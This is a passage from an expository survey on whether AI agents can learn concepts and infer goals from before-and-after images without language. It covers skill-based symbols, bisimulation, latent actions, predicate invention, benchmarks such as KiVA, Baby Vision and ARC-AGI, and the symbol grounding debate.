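Xie and colleagues made the fairest comparison of sentences and pictures as goals, because they kept the world model and the release point the same. Before each movement, a vision-language model looked at the current view and wrote one sentence describing how the next view should look and another describing how it should not. Planning with these sentences led to safe placements in 84.1% of trials. Planning with two photographs, one from the middle of the task and one from the end, led to 86.4%, a difference too small to show which works better. The photographs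 had to come from an earlier successful run with the same arrangement of objects, while the sentences didn't need an earlier run. But the release point already specified exactly where the object should go, so the sentences didn't have to convey exact position, which is what they convey worst.

Combining a sentence with a photograph would make sense. For the nudged cup, the sentence could establish that only the red cup matters, and the photograph could show its new position, three squares to the right and one back. A person could also identify the relevant object without words. For Finn and Levine's 2017 robot, a person marked the pixels that were supposed to move, and Vicarious' system learned faster when a teacher pointed. Pointing at the red cup would show the agent which object the task is about, but not that red cups in the next kitchen should move too.

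## Can concepts be learned from the effects of actions?

Vicarious' program search started from 24 instructions that people had chosen. An agent might instead form its own concepts by acting and tracking what happens. A cupboard would count as open if the agent could take a cup out of it, and a cup would count as on the tray if it stayed there when the agent let go. This works fairly well for doors, containers and grips, but much less well for "red", because a cup's colour rarely affects what anyone can do with it.

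### Learning containment by touch

Hay and colleagues trained the container-seeking agents described earlier in PixelWorld, a simulated grid of 20 by 37 squares. An agent perceives only the colours of the 3 by 3 block around itself. It can move in four directions or signal whether a concept holds. It has to learn even what an object is from the effects of its own movements.

The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and gradually favouring those that led to reward. In detection tasks, an agent earned 1 point for a correct signal and lost 1 for a wrong one. In the other tasks, it earned a reward for making the concept true and then signalling that it had. An agent could also use an earlier behaviour as a single action, with that behaviour's final signal as an extra observation. For example, the agent that checked whether it was in a container and the one that looked for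 an intact container used the same test for a corner on the right.

The researchers wrote logical descriptions of concepts, and software turned these into 96 sets of random scenes. They compared the agents with a neural network whose input was a still picture of the whole scene.

| Learner | Detecting a concept | Bringing it about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that learns each concept from scratch | 74.5% | 52.7% |
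| Agent with earlier behaviours picked for that concept | 84.9% | 74.5% |
| Agent with a shared set of 11 to 15 earlier behaviours | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Network that sees the whole scene | 79.9% | Cannot act |

The 84.9% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried up to three selections of earlier behaviours for each concept and reported the best. With the shared set, the agents only matched the network on average. They clearly beat it at telling containers from similar objects with a hole in them and, in a separate test, beat it at telling which objects they could push. The network did better on some concepts that depend on shape or arrangement, which a view of the whole scene makes easy to recognise.

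The result for containers is a little surprising, since the hole was visible in the network's picture. The network apparently didn't learn to use it from only 50 training scenes, and with more scenes it might have caught up. The evidence that reusing earlier behaviours helps is stronger. When agents had to tell whether there were one or two objects to their right, those that learned from scratch didn't look for the second object and scored 52.6%, little better than guessing. Agents with earlier behaviours climbed over the first object to check, and scored about 90%.

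In PixelWorld, people chose all the concepts, supplied the right answers and decided what the agents should learn first. The results therefore show that an agent can learn a concept through action once somebody has chosen it, but not that the agent would have chosen containment by itself.

In *Unsupervised, Bottom-up Category Discovery for Symbol Grounding with a Curious Robot* (Henry and Kennington, 2024), a small robot formed its own categories while sitting between a toy cat and a toy elephant. On each of 300 turns, it rotated, rolled forwards or backwards, and compared what it saw with what it had predicted. It favoured movements for which its predictions were improving, and split a range of movements in two once it had collected 30 observations there. These ranges were its categories, and a person could attach a word to one afterwards. In the early versions, the categories matched the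 toys only loosely. Because they were based on movement, the cat would no longer be in its category if someone moved it. The network that learned the word might still recognise the cat, because it learned from the robot's views.

### Symbols that follow from skills

If an agent already has some skills, there is a more principled way to decide which concepts it needs. *From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) starts from the purpose of these concepts, which is to let the agent tell whether a series of skills will work.

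For each skill *o*, the agent needs to know the set of states *I*(*o*) in which the skill can start. It also needs to know where the skill can end. If the agent begins somewhere in a set of states *Z*, Im(*Z*, *o*) is the set of all states it might reach by using the skill. It can then check a plan *o*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₙ from a starting set *Z*₀ one step at a time:

*Z*ⱼ = Im(*Z*ⱼ₋₁, *o*ⱼ), and the plan works if *Z*ⱼ₋₁ ⊆ *I*(*o*ⱼ) for every step *j*

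The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely inside". Konidaris and colleagues proved that an agent able to make these checks can evaluate any plan, and that any other correct test has to express the same conditions.

Suppose a robot with three skills has to move a cup from a closed cupboard to a tray. It can take the cup only if the door is open at least 60 degrees.

| Skill | Where it can start | Where the robot is afterwards |
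| --- | --- | --- |
| Open cupboard | Door shut, gripper empty | Door open 80 to 100 degrees, cup in cupboard, gripper empty |
| Take cup | Door open at least 60 degrees, cup in cupboard, gripper empty | Door open, cup in gripper |
| Place on tray | Cup in gripper | Door open, cup on tray, gripper empty |

Each set of end states lies inside the next skill's set of start states, so the plan works. If the robot tried to take the cup first, the plan would fail the first check because the door is shut. If the door sometimes stopped at 50 degrees, only some of the end states would let the robot take the cup, so it couldn't rely on the plan.

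The predicates the robot needs are names for these sets, such as "door open", "cup in gripper" and "cup on tray". Nobody has to define "open" for the robot. The word would mean "open far enough for this arm to take a cup", so a robot with a thicker arm would need a wider angle before the door counted as open. None of the sets depends on the door's colour, so the robot has no symbol for it.

The middle step works only because the robot knows that the cup is still in the cupboard after it opens the door. Considered alone, "open cupboard" can end with the cup anywhere. Konidaris and colleagues therefore also record which measurements each skill changes, and carry the others over from before:

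Im(*Z*, *o*) = Effect(*o*) ∩ Remainder(*Z*, *o*)

The symbol ∩ means "the states in both sets". Effect(*o*) is the set of states with the door open, and Remainder(*Z*, *o*) contains everything the robot knew about the cup and the gripper, which the skill doesn't change. This solves the part of the frame problem about what an action leaves unchanged, but the robot still can't tell which changes people would object to.

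Real skills sometimes fail, so the researchers replaced the sets with probabilities and tried the method on a two-armed robot that had to move a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. A switch controlled a lamp in the cupboard that was bright enough to stop the robot from detecting the bottle. Each state consisted of 30 numbers, which covered a compressed depth scan of the room, the robot's position and the angles of its joints.

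The robot learned 12 rules from using its skills 167 times. One stated that it could pick up the bottle from the cupboard only if the cupboard was open and the switch was in the "off" position. Nobody had given it symbols for either condition. Using its rules, it took about five milliseconds to plan how to move the bottle. An error in compressing one scan also led it to learn a false rule, that driving to the cupboard had about a 4% chance of flipping the switch.

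The robot formed no symbol for "bottle in cupboard" because, with one bottle and three possible places for it, "not in the cooler and not in the gripper" was enough. This rule would fail if there were a second bottle. The method gives an agent exactly the distinctions it has needed so far, which may be too few for another kitchen. The symbols also applied only to one particular cupboard, and *Learning Portable Representations* calls this dependence on the current task a major shortcoming.

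People had also programmed the robot's skills and chosen which ones it tried. *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applied the method to an agent that discovers its own goals and learns its own skills, so people no longer had to program the skills.

### When can an agent ignore colour?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have an exact test for whether a difference between two states matters, which they call *bisimulation*. Two states *s* and *t* are equivalent if they satisfy both of these conditions for every action *a*:

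1. *R*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*t*, *a*), meaning that the action earns the same reward in both.
2. Pr(*C* | *s*, *a*) = Pr(*C* | *t*, *a*) for every group *C* of equivalent states, meaning that the action is equally likely to lead to each group.

The definition looks circular because its second condition refers to equivalent states. One can avoid this by starting with all states in a single group, splitting groups wherever a condition fails, and repeating until nothing more splits.

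Suppose an agent earns 1 point for putting any cup on the tray, and the task then ends. Red and blue cups never end up in different groups, so the agent can ignore colour. Now suppose that the agent earns the point only for a red cup. The first round puts holding a red cup and holding a blue cup in different groups, because placing the red cup earns 1 point and placing the blue cup earns 0. The second round does the same for red and blue cups on the counter because, although lifting either cup earns nothing, it leads to states that are now in different groups.

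| Where the cup is | Any cup earns the point | Only a red cup earns the point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the counter | Ignore colour | Keep colour, because lifting leads to different groups |
| In the gripper | Ignore colour | Keep colour, because placing earns 1 or 0 |
| On the tray, task over | Ignore colour | Ignore colour |

The learner also has to keep colour if it predicts what an action will do. For example, if the red cups are plastic and the blue ones are china, colour predicts which cups are likely to break when dropped. The infants in Wilcox's study may have learned something similar from the red and green cups that had different uses.

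Exact equivalence is too strict for a real kitchen, where no two cups weigh precisely the same. One can measure how different two states are instead. If each action has only one possible result, the distance is

*d*(*s*, *t*) = maxₐ ( |*R*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*t*, *a*)| + γ *d*(*s′*, *t′*) )

where *s′* and *t′* are the states that follow, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later differences less weight. With γ = 0.9, the distance between a red and a blue cup is 1 in the gripper and 0.9 on the counter. If any cup earns the point, it is 0 in both places. An embedding that matched these distances would avoid a problem of planners that use goal images, in which an object's importance depends largely on how much of the picture it fills.

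Both versions depend on the reward, which is a serious problem for George's task because the agent has to form its concepts before it sees the pictures that set the task. If colour made no difference to any of its earlier tasks, the agent may have merged red cups with blue ones, and then it can't consider the rule "move the red cups". It would be safer for the agent to keep a detailed record of what it perceives and work out which differences to ignore separately for each task. It would then need some method other than bisimulation to infer from the pictures that colour matters.

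### What before-and-after pairs can prove

An agent might learn what the separate parts of a scene are by comparing many pairs of states. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is possible under certain conditions, even if nobody tells the agent what changed.

The theorem assumes that a few hidden variables determine each picture, and that some of these variables affect others, as when pressing a switch makes a lamp brighter. Between the two pictures, something sets at most one variable to a random new value. The effects may spread to other variables, but all other random influences stay the same. Under these assumptions, if two models predict the same distribution of picture pairs, they must have the same variables and causal connections, although the variables may have different names and be measured on different scales.

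An example shows why pairs help. Suppose the real variables are the position of a cup and the angle of a door, and a rival model uses the cup's position and the sum of the two numbers. Both descriptions contain the same information, so single pictures may not show which is right. When someone swings the door to a random angle, the new sum in the rival model depends on where the cup was. The theorem assumes that a variable's new value doesn't depend on anything else in the scene, so the rival model doesn't fit the pairs.

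The researchers tested a network based on this idea using pictures of a simulated robot arm that pressed touch-sensitive lights, some of which affected others. The network scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means it separated the variables perfectly. A similar network that assumed the variables were independent scored 0.34. In tests with simpler artificial data, performance declined when there were more than about ten variables.

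A kitchen breaks nearly all of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens in a kitchen |
| --- | --- |
| At most one variable changes directly in each pair | Someone moves three cups at once |
| The new value doesn't depend on the rest of the scene | People put a cup where there is space on the tray |
| Every variable changes directly in some pair | Nobody moves the sink |
| Each variable is one number on a continuous scale | A cup is either on the tray or not |
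| The picture reflects every variable | The cupboard door hides the plates |
| All other random influences stay the same | A cloud passes and the coffee cools |

Brehmer and colleagues think the second assumption is probably the least realistic. The fourth is also a problem, because their network had difficulty separating the variables when they used lights that were only on or off. The proof also fails if a variable has several dimensions, so it doesn't cover a cup's position as a single variable. The sink matters less, because an agent might still recover some of the other variables.

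As for the last assumption, *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) classes these pairs as *counterfactual* knowledge, or knowledge of how the same situation would have looked if one thing had been different. Two photographs taken ten minutes apart don't provide that much information.

Even if every assumption held, the agent would learn variables such as "how far to the right this cup is", not the concept of a cup. It would also need many pairs. The theorem is good evidence that pictures of changes can reveal causal structure without words, but it doesn't explain how an agent could work out a rule from one pair.

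### Codes for the changes in a video

Videos contain far more before-and-after pairs than anyone could photograph, but they rarely come with a record of the actions. Researchers have therefore tried to infer a *latent action*, a short code for the change from one frame to the next.

*Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual method, which trains two networks together. One receives both frames and produces a code, and the other uses the first frame and the code to predict the second frame. The code is too small to describe the whole picture, but it only has to describe what changed, because the predicting network already has the first frame. Researchers can then train an agent to choose codes, and use a few recordings with known actions to translate the codes into real movements.

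Some systems represent actions using only a fixed list of codes. Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) learned eight codes from videos of platform games, and people could use them to control the games it generated. LAPA learned its codes from videos in order to train robots. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation of why such lists work well in practice.

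In principle, latent actions could solve George's task without words. The first network would turn the two pictures into a code, and the second would apply that code to a picture of the new kitchen to produce a goal image. But training on frames a fraction of a second apart would probably teach the agent codes like "the hand moves left" rather than "the red cups go to the tray". A code's small size also doesn't guarantee that it will mean the same thing in another room.

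The codes also describe changes that nobody made on purpose. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified version of the method and linked it to *principal component analysis*, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most. If a curtain blowing in the wind changes the picture more than a moving cup does, a short code may well describe the curtain. Camera movement causes a similar problem. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) suggests describing each transition with several codes instead of one, so that different codes can stand for changes in different parts of the picture.

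An experiment in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) suggests that latent actions can be learned from videos with distracting movement if the network doesn't have to predict that movement. When the researchers added such movement to their videos, the latent actions became useless, whichever type of network processed the pictures. When they then removed the movement from the frame that the second network had to predict, but left it in the frames that the networks received, the latent actions became as good as those learned from clean videos.

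So the networks can ignore a curtain if they are trained to predict everything else. But that training requires a second copy of the video without the curtain, which nobody has for a kitchen video. The paper's practical alternative is to use representations from vision-language models, which researchers can direct towards the relevant objects with a prompt. The agent can detect changes without language, but here language helps it decide which ones matter, which was also the difficulty with the nudged blue cup.

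### Inventing predicates with and without language

Other researchers try to get predicates directly, an approach they call *predicate invention*. Some systems rely only on a robot's own experience, while others use suggestions from a vision-language model.

In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026), a robot picked up objects at random and put them down on or near others. A network learned to encode the objects as zeros and ones and to predict from this code how each object would move. Some digits described one object, and others described a relation between two. The researchers didn't specify what the digits should mean. A digit for "this cup is on that one", for instance, would help with prediction because lifting the lower cup also moves the upper one.

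The system then counts the outcomes of each action. If a stack stayed up in eight of ten similar attempts, the rule for stacking gets an 80% chance of success. To make a plan, the system creates several versions of its rules, with one outcome for each action, and looks for a plan in each version. It checks the most common plans first, using a second network that predicts exact positions. If no plan passes, it runs a slower search through the predicted positions directly. Dogangun and colleagues report that this worked about as well as always using the slower search, with much less computation. But people gave the system the position and type of each object, and the ability to pick things up and place them.

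In *Joint Discovery of Object and Action Symbols through Effect Prediction* (Kilic, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), a robot moved its arm at random and recorded how objects moved, the force on its wrist and whether its gripper touched anything. At first its network predicted only force and contact, which was enough to distinguish pushing from picking up. It then learned to predict movement as well, which separated a push to the left from a push to the right. To classify a new object, the robot tried a few actions on it and chose the known category whose effects were most similar. This method can separate objects that look alike but behave differently, and it led to more precise plans than grouping new objects by appearance.

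Neither robot could have formed the concept "red". One received only the positions and types of objects, and the other received depth images, which contain no colour. Adding colour to the input wouldn't necessarily help, because training encourages the networks to represent colour only if it improves their predictions. A similar robot with colour vision could learn "on" from stacking cups without learning "red" if the colour of the cups didn't affect what happened.

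A vision-language model can suggest such a predicate immediately. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a recording of a robot's actions and prompts it for concepts that would help with planning. It then turns the suggestions into Python code that tests whether each predicate is true. The code reads the features of objects from a ready-made description of the scene, so the system doesn't have to recognise them in an image. *PDDL-ART* (2026) uses vision-language models to obtain symbols from demonstrations. Both approaches can draw on a huge range of human concepts, but those concepts come from models trained on text.

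Demonstrations can also help without a language model. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) learns relations between objects from unlabelled demonstrations, then learns skills that bring those relations about. Someone who repeatedly moves red cups and leaves blue ones gives the agent a reason to represent colour, even though both respond to its gripper in the same way. An agent that learns only from its own random movements doesn't get this evidence, because those movements don't show which cups somebody wants moved.

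## How well do current AI systems read a change from pictures?

A vision-language model can learn the concepts "red" and "cup" from the many captioned pictures of both in its training data, so it doesn't have to learn them by pushing cups around. To solve George's puzzle, it has to identify which of its concepts fits a change and then apply that concept to something else. In 2024 and 2025 the best models were surprisingly bad at this. Progress has been fast since then, and some of the tests that exposed the weakness are now nearly solved.

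### Applying a change to another object

Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024), in *KiVA*, reduced the puzzle to a form that a three-year-old can handle. The viewer sees an everyday object before and after one change. The object might turn green, double in size, rotate or become its own mirror image, or another object like it might appear. The viewer then answers three multiple-choice questions:

1. What kind of change was it? For example, it was a change of number rather than colour. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.
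2. What exactly changed? For example, there is one more object. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.
3. Which of three changes to a different object is the same change? Guessing would again be right 33% of the time.

Viewers got the third question even if they had failed the others, so they could succeed without being able to describe the change.

The researchers gave ten puzzles each to 42 children aged three to five and also tested 250 adults. The children scored well above chance at describing the changes and could usually apply them to new objects, though rotation was a little harder. Adults made almost no mistakes.

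The four AI models did worse on each successive question. Three of them were better than the children at recognising that a change involved colour or rotation. But when applying the change, even the best model, GPT-o1, did worse than the children on number and reflection, and LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS did no better than guessing. Even when told the correct rule, the models often failed to pick out the same change in a new object if it involved number, rotation or reflection, so in these cases a correct description in words wasn't enough to give a model a usable concept.

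Some of the failures began with errors in perceiving the pictures. When the two pictures were identical, LLaVA-1.5 and MANTIS reported a change every time. GPT-o1 did better on colour, size and number when it received the pictures separately instead of in one combined image, but not on rotation or reflection.

*KiVA* is much easier than the kitchen task because its instructions list the possible kinds of change, which rules out most wrong answers, and because the viewer never has to work out which objects should stay put. In a harder version of *KiVA*, the new object started out different from the first in size, colour, number or orientation, and some of the changes were more complicated. None of the ten children who tried it did better than chance, while adults still did almost perfectly.

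Yiu and colleagues tested whether the verbal questions affected the answers by giving 20 other children and 200 other adults only the third question, using number, rotation and reflection. The adults were just as accurate but slower, and the children were less accurate. Perhaps describing a change helps a child to apply it, but the questions also made the children spend longer on the first pair of pictures and look for a difference. An experimenter who pointed back and forth between the pictures might have helped just as much. The questions made GPT-o1 better at rotation, worse at reflection and no different on number.

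These experiments used the December 2024 version of GPT-o1, so its scores are useful for understanding how a model can fail, but they don't show what current models can do.

### Do models lose something by putting pictures into words?

In January 2026, leading models still had trouble with the kind of puzzles found in books for young children. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions that require close looking but little knowledge. Some ask the viewer to follow one line through a tangle, find the odd one out or match an object to its shadow. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7% correctly, compared with 94.1% for adults. In a pilot study, it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. On the tangled lines, it scored 13.2% and adults scored 89.5%.

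Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a "verbalization bottleneck". A model that answers in words has to turn what it sees into words, and some of what it sees has no short description. "Three red cups on a counter" is a good summary of a photograph, but it leaves out which way each handle points. A person following one line through a tangle would trace it with a finger instead of describing it.

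The researchers therefore adapted 280 of the questions so that a model could answer by drawing on the picture instead of in words. Image and video generators showed promise at following lines and spotting small differences, where the models that answered in words had struggled, but they were still unreliable. This modestly supports the explanation, because the generators differ from the other models in many ways besides how they answer. A model could also lose the details before it answers, when its vision system compresses the picture into an embedding.

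Six months later, most of the gap had gone. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives these scores on the same test for models that could run Python code:

| Model | Score with Python |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% |

Python may help models avoid the bottleneck, because they can write code to enlarge part of a picture or follow a line pixel by pixel without having to describe the line. Moonshot AI doesn't report scores without Python for this test, but in its results on other tests the benefit varies widely. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about images, Python doubled Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. On MMMU-Pro, which depends more on academic knowledge, it raised the score only from 81.2% to 86.5%. None of the five models reached 60% on Moonshot AI's own test of basic perception,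 though it's hard to judge how bad that is without a human score. Models can now solve most of these children's puzzles, but they may do so by measuring the pictures, while a child would just look.

### Noticing what stayed the same

An agent that compares two pictures also has to recognise when something has only seemed to change. If someone spreads out a row of three cups, the row gets longer but there are still three cups. Psychologists call the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes *conservation*, and have tested it in children since Jean Piaget's work in the mid-20th century.

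Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, tested 112 models on frames from videos. In one video, somebody pours liquid into a glass of a different shape, and the model has to judge whether the amount has stayed the same. Other videos test number, length and size. Each of the 192 videos has a matching one in which the quantity changes. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The models scored between about 20% and 69%, and most were only slightly above chance. Six people who answered a sample of the questions got 98.35% right.

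The matching videos matter because a model that always answers "the same" would average 50% without looking at the videos. Many models did something close to this, and those that did better when the quantity stayed the same tended to do worse when it changed. Luo and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model got both videos in a pair right. Each question has three possible answers, so random guessing would get both right about 11% of the time. Of the 112 models, 82 got less than 10% of the pairs right. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more than a third right.

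The preference for "the same" seems to come mostly from the wording of the questions. When the researchers replaced every frame with a blank white image, the models still gave that answer roughly 70% to 85% of the time. When the quantity hadn't changed, so that "the same" was correct, they gave it only about 60% of the time with the real frames. Many of them therefore did worse on these questions with the real frames than they would have with blank ones.

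Adding language didn't solve the problem either. Asking the models to reason step by step made them worse at judging number and length and made no clear difference for volume and size. With detailed written descriptions of the videos, the models still preferred the answer "the same" for number and length, but the preference reversed for volume and size. Showing more frames didn't reliably help. The researchers examined one small model more closely and found that when it wrongly answered "the same", its attention was higher on the first frame and lower on the later ones. That model may have been judging the end state largely from the start state, which could cause an agent comparing two photographs of a kitchen to miss what had changed.

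These results don't establish that a gap exists today, because the three best models all date from 2025 and *Baby Vision* shows how much can change in half a year. A more recent test, *SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some difficulty with physical changes lasted into 2026. A model sees several photographs of a real room, reads about a change, such as moving a chair, and then answers a question about how the room would look afterwards. The best of 21 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for random answers. But *SpaceCast-Bench* didn't include any version of GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable, so it doesn't measure the best models at the end of 2026 either.

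Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 45.3% when one object moved or disappeared and 69.4% when the whole room rotated. That is a bad sign for tidying a kitchen, where most changes involve objects being moved or removed. The hardest questions also differed between models. Qwen3.7-Plus was right 80.4% of the time about which objects would move along with another, such as a cup on a book that someone slides, but only 51.4% of the time about distances.

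The weakness may come from too little relevant training rather than from the models' basic design. When Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on similar questions, its score rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, higher than any of the 21 models had scored. It also improved on six other tests of spatial reasoning, so it had learned more than the format of the questions.

### Rules shown only by example

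All the tests described so far put at least part of the problem into words. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, leaves the rule unstated. The solver has to infer it from a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and its output. In a made-up example, the rule moves every red square to the right-hand edge and leaves the blue squares in place. The solver then has to produce the output for a new input grid, with every square coloured correctly.

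ARC poses George's puzzle without the kitchen. It is closer to that puzzle than *KiVA* is, because the solver gets no list of possible changes and has to work out which objects the rule covers. Yiu and colleagues object that the rules are arbitrary and that everyday life doesn't require this skill. That is a fair criticism of ARC as a test of ordinary vision, but it matters less when testing whether a system can infer a rule from states alone.

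Current models have almost solved both the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, and a harder set, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reports in *Results* that GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second in November 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 matched GPT-6.2 on the first and scored within two points of it on the second.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a model sees. ARC's files store each grid as a table of numbers, with one number for each colour, so a model can work on a puzzle without seeing a picture. An agent in a kitchen has no such table. It would first have to find the cups, and the models in *KiVA* and *Baby Vision* often went wrong at that step.

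People can put most ARC rules into words. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2022) had one person study the example grids and write instructions. Another person then tried to produce the output from only the instructions and the new input. The resulting collection, LARC, has working instructions for 88% of the puzzles. So a model that reasoned entirely in words could in principle solve most of ARC. But the study doesn't show that people needed words to find the rules, since they might have seen each rule first and described it afterwards.

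### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 removes the examples as well. It consists of turn-based games on a grid, with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to try the controls, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how much of the game the player completes and how few actions it needs. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions they typically take.

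When the test came out in March 2026, leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, three companies had models above 97%.

| Model and date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6, July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6, September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
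| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2, November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The table shows that a model can be very good at finding a rule in examples and still do very badly in a game. In July, GPT-5.6 had nearly solved the first two tests but scored under 8% on the third, and Inkling 2 Small had similar results in November. The kitchen task falls between the two kinds of test. The second photograph gives the agent an example of success, so it doesn't have to discover the goal by trial and error, but it may have to explore a new kitchen to find the tray.

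Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two of them. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. ARC Prize ran each harness with several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

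| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra could keep its earlier reasoning, the amount of new reasoning hardly affected its results. Under the Standard harness, where it kept only its notes between moves, Astra did far worse even at maximum effort. This shortfall therefore came mostly from losing what it had already worked out, not from failing to understand the games.

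The comparison doesn't settle what form Astra's hidden reasoning takes, because ARC Prize can't see that reasoning. This may be another verbalization bottleneck, with the notes too crude to express what Astra knew. Or the hidden reasoning may also consist of words, and the notes may have left too much out.

The notes that Astra did write were very unlike ordinary prose, because it developed a shorthand for each game. In a game with mechanisms that grow and shrink, one plan listed the steps in order as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify mechanisms by their colour. In another game, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. Other notes recorded where to click for each operation.

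Like Vicarious' programs, this shorthand describes states that aren't on the screen yet and separates objects from operations, so Astra can apply "extend" to one mechanism after another. The main difference is that people gave Vicarious' system its 24 instructions, while Astra worked out what the controls in each game did and then named them.

Astra went further in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened. Together, these programs amount to a world model that Astra built during the game and could correct. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools, so the PRO-LONG results can't be compared directly with theirs.

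With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, though, Astra also took fewer actions than the median person who completed the level on 96% of levels. On average, it took about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. Astra was efficient only in the number of actions, since the run cost over $17,000 in computing.

Success in these games may not carry over to a kitchen. ARC Prize points out that the games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. Pressing the same button in the same state always has the same effect, whereas a cup can slip. A game also ends when the player wins, but a kitchen has no built-in signal that the cups are where somebody wanted them, or that moving the blue one was a mistake.

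### How much of this depends on language?

Astra and its successors can clearly work out a goal that nobody has stated. Two years earlier, it was reasonable to doubt that a system trained mainly on text would ever do this in an unfamiliar world. But a model can still bring language to a game that has no instructions. ARC Prize designed the games to require only very basic knowledge, the kind that proponents of core knowledge attribute to infants, but a model can also use what it has read about mazes, guards and patrols to guess what a moving square is for. Astra's notes are full of English words such as "extend" and "facing".

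If Astra succeeded with words banned from its notes, that would show only that it could use its concepts without words, as with adults who have aphasia. To find out whether the concepts could form without language, researchers would have to keep text out of its training.

Yiu and colleagues report a small experiment of this kind in an appendix. They gave *KiVA*'s third question to a large vision model that Bai and colleagues had trained without any text. Because the model can't process a written question, they arranged the pictures in a grid with the bottom right corner missing. The completed pair at the top showed the change, and the model had to fill in the result for the new object. They took the answer the model rated most probable as its choice.

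The network solved some of the puzzles, which is direct evidence that a network can apply a change to a new object without having learned from language. Like the models trained on text, it was better at colour and size than at number and spatial changes. Colour and size may be easier because continuing a visual pattern is often enough, whereas adding one object requires keeping track of how many there were. The shared weakness suggests that training on text hadn't helped the other models of that period much with number and rotation, though the networks differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

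## Does understanding language depend on concepts formed before it?

In the 2020 interview, George argued that concepts can form without language, and that real language understanding requires the concepts people learn by seeing and acting. If that is right, an agent that learned only from text could talk about the red cups without understanding what it was saying.

### A nail in the ceiling

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, George gave the sentence "Sally pounded a nail on the ceiling" and asked whether the nail was horizontal or vertical. Fridman said it was vertical and explained that he had pictured the scene. One could also ask whether Sally was standing on something, and whether it could have been a light bulb. George thinks people store the knowledge behind such answers in their visual and motor systems, have most of it by the age of five, and use language to access it. He called language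 "simulation control", meaning that words direct the listener's mind to set up a scene and check something in it.

George accepted that a program could learn from text that cows are often on grass, but he considered this an association rather than a concept. He thought larger language models would become more impressive without acquiring meaning, because much of the necessary information isn't in the text. Hardly anyone writes down that walking forwards is easier than walking backwards, or that doctors wear underwear. Fridman suggested that a network might learn such facts if it had to compress a huge amount of text. George thought this could happen only if a fact helped to compress some other text. More facts may meet that condition than he assumed, since a network that has learned that people stumble when they walk backwards can better predict what happens next in many stories.

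The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty in 1990, the *symbol grounding problem*. Someone who tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese could look up definition after definition and never learn what any word refers to. Harnad's solution was to connect some words directly to things a person can perceive and handle, and to define the others using those words. *Language writ large* applies this to ChatGPT, which it describes as having no such connection. It suggests that some of the model's coherence comes from constraints that are built into language and become apparent at a very large scale.

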